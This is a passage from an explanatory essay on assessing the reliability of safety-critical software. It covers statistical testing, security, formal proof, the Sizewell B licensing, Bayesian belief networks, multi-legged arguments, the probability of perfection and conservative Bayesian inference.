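Daniels and Tudor use counter and leap-year examples to challenge the assumption of a constant failure probability. They also object to saving time by running many copies at once. A million copies running for an hour each accumulate a million hours, but they don't show whether the program will survive its second hour. This is a good objection to Butler and Finelli's 10,000 copies and to any fleet of emulators. Designers can partly answer it by resetting the software periodically, as Littlewood and Strigini suggested in 2000, so that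 no run in service lasts longer than the test runs. Ladkin makes a similar point about demands, that every trial has to start from a known state, usually with the memory cleared. Periodic resets aren't an option for a system that has to run for months without a restart.

The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. Daniels and Tudor accept that assuming a constant failure probability may be reasonable for a simple interlock that keeps no memory of earlier runs, and Littlewood and Strigini agree that nobody can test an airliner's software to 10⁻⁹ in advance. Littlewood and Strigini's main worry was that a general attack on statistics would discourage people from testing the many systems with modest targets, for which statistical testing works.

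For autonomous vehicles, the operating records may also lack detail that assessors need. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) considered a monitor that decides whether to override a car's planned movement. It can fail by missing a danger or by intervening needlessly, but a coarse record may show only that it failed. They found that such records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. It is also hard to judge whether the monitor acted correctly, which is known as the oracle problem. If the car brakes and no accident follows, analysts have to simulate what would have happened without braking, and the simulation may be wrong. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025), which cites Littlewood and Strigini's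 1993 paper, concerns tests built from selected traffic situations. Salako and Muhammad describe it as a call for firmer statistical grounds for deciding when to stop testing, how much risk remains and how far to trust a simulation.

### Attackers and operators

Near the end of the talk, Littlewood named security as one of two harder problems. If a program fails on just one input in a trillion, random testing will almost certainly miss that input, and in ordinary use this hardly matters. But an attacker who discovers the input can send it every time, which raises the probability of failure on demand from almost zero to one. Daniels and Tudor describe a related danger, in which someone hides a function in the software and sets it to run only under chosen conditions. The program may build up an excellent record over years of normal operation before those conditions occur.

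Littlewood said in 2005 that researchers had done very little work on assessing security in terms of probability, although some of the reliability techniques probably applied. There is uncertainty to measure, since nobody knows which weaknesses attackers will find or when. But a tester can't draw a representative sample of future attacks when attackers choose them in response to the defences. Security can also conflict with the evidence for reliability, because an urgent security update changes the program, and under the nuclear industry's rule the tester would then have to start testing again.

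The other problem was that systems almost always include people and organisations. An alarm's safety benefit, for example, depends on how often it misses a danger or sounds for no reason, and also on how well its operators are trained and whether they still believe it. In 2000, Littlewood and Strigini gave the example of air traffic control. People had not considered its software safety-critical because controllers could take over by hand if it failed. As traffic grew, taking over became harder, so the same failure could become more dangerous even though the program had not changed.

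## Proof, expert judgement and the combination of evidence

An assessor usually has more evidence about a program than its test results. Littlewood listed three other sources: the quality of the development process, static analysis (examining the code without running it), and expert judgement. He wanted a formal way to combine them.

### What a proof establishes

A mathematical proof is the most that static analysis can offer. The slides do not discuss proof, but Littlewood and Strigini did in 1993. Engineers can prove that a design has a certain property, such as that its parts will never all be stuck waiting for each other. They can also prove that each stage of development, from formal specification to finished code, agrees with the one before it. A proof can cover inputs that no tester would try.

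One of Littlewood and Strigini's two objections was that proofs can contain errors, whether people or software produced them. An assessor could in principle give each proof a probability of being wrong, but would struggle to determine that probability. Even an assessor who knew that a proof was wrong could not infer the program's failure rate from this, because the rate could still be very low or very high.

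Their deeper objection was that a proof concerns a formal description of the program and its environment, which may not match reality. Other engineers guard against this with a safety margin, for example by building a bridge to hold twice its expected load. Software has no general equivalent of load, so its designers can't do the same.

Verified software has improved a great deal since then. In 2009 Klein and colleagues reported the formal verification of seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls what other programs can do). A program confirmed every step of the proof that the kernel's C code meets its specification. This largely removes the worry about errors in proofs, but the deeper objection remains, because the proof assumed that the compiler and the hardware worked correctly, and no proof of this kind can show that the specification describes what the system should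 do.

In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might eventually give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but said that no such problems existed yet. Looking back in 2011, they agreed that the tools had improved, but complained that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. Without such records, an assessor still has little basis for quantifying confidence in a proof.

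### Dependability cases and confidence

Littlewood wanted to combine all the evidence in a dependability case. This is an argument that uses evidence and assumptions to support a claim about the system at a stated level of confidence, meaning the assessor's probability that the claim is true.

A claim means little without its confidence level, because the same evidence supports different claims at different levels of confidence. Littlewood pointed out in 2007 that 4,602 failure-free tests justify 99% confidence in a pfd below 10⁻³, 90% confidence in one below 0.5 × 10⁻³ and 50% confidence in one below 0.15 × 10⁻³. He asked whether his audience would fly in an aircraft if the regulator were 0.1% confident that its software met the 10⁻⁹ target.

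Confidence depends on how strong the evidence is and on how likely the assumptions are to be true. Littlewood conjectured in 2005 that doubt about the assumptions is harder to handle than weakness in the evidence. This is plausible, because if the only weakness is too few tests, the assessor can calculate how many more to run. But if the oracle may be faulty, running more tests with the same oracle won't resolve that doubt.

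### The licensing of Sizewell B

The Sizewell B reactor showed how hard it can be to agree on confidence in a system, even for a modest target. Its protection system combines a software-based primary system with a simpler, hardwired secondary system, and either can act if the other fails. Together they needed a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻⁷. The original plan required 10⁻⁴ from the software and 10⁻³ from the secondary system.

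*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, gives the fullest account. The evidence for the software included the quality of its production, testing and extensive static analysis. Experts in the nuclear industry could not agree that this evidence supported a claim of 10⁻⁴ with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant's safety case then found that the secondary system could support a stronger claim. Littlewood put that claim at 10⁻⁴, which meant the software needed to support a claim of only 10⁻³, and the regulators accepted this.

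Nobody stated how confident the regulators were in either figure, or how confident they needed to be. According to Littlewood, they seemed to reason that they had some confidence in 10⁻⁴, but not enough, so they would claim only 10⁻³ and treat that as true. He called the regulators honest and extremely competent, but they had no theory for judging whether this step was sound.

A government advisory group later considered a remedy, the principle of being "as confident as reasonably practicable", to match British safety law, which already expects risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable". Nobody had adopted the new principle when Bishop and colleagues wrote their paper.

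### How a little doubt limits a claim

Bishop and colleagues worked out when the Sizewell reasoning is justified. Suppose an assessor has confidence 1 − x that the pfd is no worse than y, and will say nothing more. In the worst case, the pfd is exactly y if the claim is true, and the program fails every time if the claim is false. The probability of failure on the next demand is then at most

y(1 − x) + x = x + y − xy.

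With 99% confidence in a pfd of 10⁻³, this comes to about 0.011, or eleven times the figure claimed. Nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt, so strengthening the claim to 10⁻⁶ at the same confidence would still give just over 0.01. To treat a pfd of 10⁻³ as true, the assessor needs 99.91% confidence in 10⁻⁴.

The result can never be smaller than the doubt x. By this reasoning, an assessor could treat 10⁻⁹ as true only if their chance of being wrong were less than one in a billion. It is hard to imagine anyone justifying that much confidence in an argument that depends on specifications, test equipment and human judgement.

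Some failure-free operation helps greatly because it rules out the possibility that the program always fails. An assessor who begins with 99% confidence in a pfd of 0.5 × 10⁻³ can initially claim a pfd no better than 0.0105. After just 50 failure-free demands, this figure falls to 0.00057. Reasoning like that at Sizewell can therefore be sound if the assessor has good grounds for the initial confidence and then sees some successful operation. But the calculation assumes a perfect oracle and representative demands. The figure also cannot fall below the original 0.5 × 10⁻³, however many demands succeed, unless the assessor has further beliefs about how good the program might be.

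### Bayesian belief networks

For more complicated arguments, Littlewood suggested Bayesian belief networks (BBNs). A BBN is a graph whose nodes are uncertain quantities and whose arrows show which quantities depend on which. The example on his slide connected the faults present at the start, the faults found, the faults delivered, the failures in testing and operation, and the pfd. For each node, experts state how probable its values are, given the values of the nodes that point to it. When someone enters evidence about one node, software updates the beliefs about all the others.

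*Bayesian Belief Network Model for the Safety Assessment of Nuclear Computer-based Systems*, by Fenton, Littlewood and colleagues, presents a network for part of the assessment of nuclear software. Bayesian belief networks (BBNs) are attractive because they let an assessor combine judgement with data, which Littlewood considered vital for software. He also saw that they could encourage "over-enthusiastic use of expert knowledge". People are very poor at expressing their beliefs as probabilities, and even deciding where the network's arrows should go is difficult. He advised using BBNs "with caution and humility" and trusting simple ones more than complex ones.

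### Arguments with two legs

Engineers often give a system two different channels so that one can work when the other fails. Littlewood hoped that arguments could work the same way. In a multi-legged argument, two or more lines of evidence support the same claim, and one may hold up if another rests on a false assumption. Some standards already recommended this, including the British defence standard 00-55, which suggested one leg based on proof and another on statistical testing. But the justification was informal, and nobody could say how much confidence a second leg added.

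In 2005 Littlewood said he was trying to formalise the idea with a special BBN. Littlewood and Wright (2007) published the result in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, which analyses a simple protection system claimed to have a pfd below 10⁻³. In the testing leg, the program passed every test, and in the verification leg, it was successfully verified against its specification.

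A wrong oracle would undermine the testing leg, and a wrong specification would undermine the verification leg. These errors are likely to occur together, since whoever builds the oracle probably works from the specification. Littlewood and Wright also made the pessimistic assumptions that a wrong oracle misses every failure and that every program passes verification against a wrong specification.

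In one example, each leg alone left a doubt of 0.12 about the claim, and the two together left 0.045. That is a worthwhile gain, but the remaining doubt is about three times the 0.0144 that would result if the legs were independent.

In another example, the remaining doubt depends heavily on how the assumptions are connected. The assessor is 80% confident in the specification and sees 4,602 failure-free tests and a successful verification. With this same evidence, the doubt is 0.00022 if the oracle is certain to be right whenever the specification is wrong, but 0.098, over 400 times as much, if the oracle is certain to be wrong in that case.

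### When good news lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright also found cases that surprised them. In one, an assessor started with 99.6% confidence in the claim, saw the program pass 17,921 tests without a failure, and ended with only 66.8%.

The assessor's initial beliefs explain why. They implied a pfd of about 4 × 10⁻⁴, which meets the target but should produce about seven failures in that many tests. The chance of seeing no failures was below 1% if the oracle was right, but seeing none was certain if it was wrong. The perfect result therefore raised the probability that the oracle was wrong from 0.6% to 47%. Because the assessor believed that a wrong oracle often went with a wrong specification, the probability that the specification was wrong also rose, from 0.4% to 33%. The assessor expected a program built to a wrong specification to fail on about a third of demands.

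Their other surprise concerned the second leg. Here are the levels of confidence in the claim for one set of initial beliefs:

| Evidence | Confidence that the pfd is below 10⁻³ |
|---|---|
| None | 80.01% |
| Successful verification only | 96.59% |
| 10,006 failure-free tests only | 99.96% |
| Both | 96.71% |

Verification helps when it is the only evidence, but adding it to the tests increases the doubt almost ninetyfold. This assessor gave the program only about a 1% chance of being perfect, and thought an imperfect program would almost never pass verification against a correct specification. When the program passed, a wrong specification became a much more likely explanation, and doubt about the specification rose from 0.04% after the tests alone to 3.7% after both tests and verification.

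A system with two channels, either of which is sufficient, can never be less reliable than its better channel alone, so the analogy between systems and arguments fails here. Littlewood and Wright admitted that some of the beliefs in this example seemed unrealistic, such as near certainty that the specification was correct. Their model left out other relevant evidence, including staff competence, and they took no position on whether real experts would encounter these effects. They searched for the opposite case, in which adding successful tests to a supportive verification lowers confidence, and did not find one.

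The testing example seems more realistic than the verification example, since anyone might become suspicious of a test that nothing ever fails. The verification example relies heavily on the assumption that any program will pass against a wrong specification. In practice, a wrong specification is often mostly right, so a bad program would probably still fail.

Littlewood and Wright found the reasons for these results by working through the algebra, which had twelve adjustable parameters even for this small network. They warned that someone who only entered numbers into a BBN tool might never notice such effects, and might believe results they would reject if they understood them.

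### The probability of perfection

Littlewood dismissed claims of perfection as "never believable" in his 2005 abstract in the ICSE programme. In later work he often assigns a probability to perfection, which he defines as the absence of any fault that could ever cause the failure in question. The two positions are compatible, because an assessor can reject certainty and still think there is an even chance that a simple program has no such faults. The idea predates the talk, as Bertolino and Strigini compared evidence of perfection with estimates of failure rates in 1998.

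In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini argued that evidence of good practice supports the claim that a program may be perfect. Careful developers try to avoid or remove every fault, and if they succeed, the program is perfect. If they don't, knowing that they were careful is little help in judging whether the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁵. Bishop and colleagues similarly thought that experts would find it easier to say "there is a chance they got it completely right" about a simple program than to say that a complex one has faults but an extremely small pfd.

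Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection*, identify two uses for a probability of perfection, one of which is to assess the chance that a system never fails. A program with a 90% probability of perfection has at least a 90% chance of never failing, however long people use it. For a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that flies 100 million hours in total, this gives roughly the same assurance as a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. An assessor could therefore meet the purpose of the 10⁻⁹ requirement without measuring a rate that small.

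Their other use is for systems with two channels. Assessors can't simply multiply the channels' pfds, because both may fail on the same difficult demands. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, considered a conventional channel A, which probably has faults, and a channel B so simple and thoroughly analysed that it may be perfect. If B is perfect, the system never fails. If B is imperfect, the worst case is that it fails whenever A does. This gives

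probability of system failure ≤ (pfd of A) × (probability that B is not perfect).

Multiplying is valid here because B's perfection doesn't vary from one demand to the next, so a demand that is difficult for A can't make B less perfect. If A has a pfd of 10⁻³ and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the system's pfd is at most 10⁻⁵.

This removes one kind of dependence but leaves another, because an assessor who is wrong about A may well be wrong about B too. In a separate paper on two-channel systems, Zhao and colleagues extended the approach to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

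The probability that a program is perfect is hard to estimate. Passing a test never lowers it, because a perfect program passes every test. But passing may raise it very little, since a program whose only fault appears once in 5,000 years will also pass almost any test. The best evidence would be a record of how many similar, carefully verified programs turned out to have no faults. Compiling that record again requires deciding which programs are similar, and data on how often proofs turn out to be wrong are still missing.

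### Reasoning from the worst case

All these methods require someone to state their beliefs before the tests begin, and few people can honestly describe a whole probability distribution. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs they can justify, such as the probability that the pfd lies in each of a few ranges. The method then gives the worst result among all the distributions that fit those beliefs. The calculation by Bishop and colleagues is an early example.

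Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derived a general solution for predicting whether a program will survive a given number of future demands. They showed how much an assessor's unstated beliefs can affect the result. An assessor who treats every pfd between 0 and 1 as equally likely needs 4,602 failure-free demands to be 99% confident that the next 46 will succeed. Salako and Muhammad then kept only the probabilities that this assumption gives to three ranges: below 10⁻⁶, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, and above 10⁻⁴. In the worst case consistent with those three probabilities, the assessor needs 46,861 failure-free demands, about ten times as many.

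A failure during testing can have an even worse effect. If the assessor has specified only two ranges, a single failure reduces the guaranteed probability of future success to zero, however many tests succeed before or after it. The failure rules out perfection, and the assessor has stated no other belief that limits how bad the program could be. Salako and Muhammad defend this result because, in their view, it shows the assessor which unfavourable possibilities the stated beliefs do not exclude.

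The method still depends on judgement, because someone has to justify the probabilities for each range. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that for ultra-high reliability those initial beliefs would strongly influence the answer. Littlewood and Strigini had similarly found in 1993 that only someone already very confident could end up confident enough. The worst case also depends on what is being predicted. The beliefs that give the worst prediction for the next demand generally differ from those that give the worst prediction for the next thousand, so an assessor cannot calculate one cautious figure and use it for every prediction.

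### Confidence in a whole safety case

A safety case may contain hundreds of claims, each supporting another, and engineers still disagree about whether to quantify confidence in them. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, propose checking the logic and looking for objections that could defeat it before estimating how confident an assessor should be. They had previously added up the doubts in all the supporting claims, which is conservative but becomes useless as the number of claims grows. With 100 claims at 99% confidence each, the doubts add up to 100%, so the method guarantees nothing about the conclusion.

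Their new method treats claims differently depending on how they are related. For example, two independent checks for the same problem can increase confidence, while claims about separate parts of a system need weights. Where claims depend on each other in complicated ways, they recommend a BBN, and they adapt the testing leg of Littlewood and Wright's network as an example. With their made-up numbers, an incorrect system has a 33% chance of passing its tests, largely because the oracle is poor. If the assessor first requires evidence that the specification is easy to test against, the chance falls to 13%.

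Bloomfield and Rushby say that the probabilities in this example were "plucked from the air". They think such a model is mainly useful for showing which doubts matter most, so that engineers know what evidence to collect next. This is a more modest use than certifying a number, and it fits Littlewood's advice about humility. But a regulator who has to compare a system with a numerical target still needs defensible probabilities.
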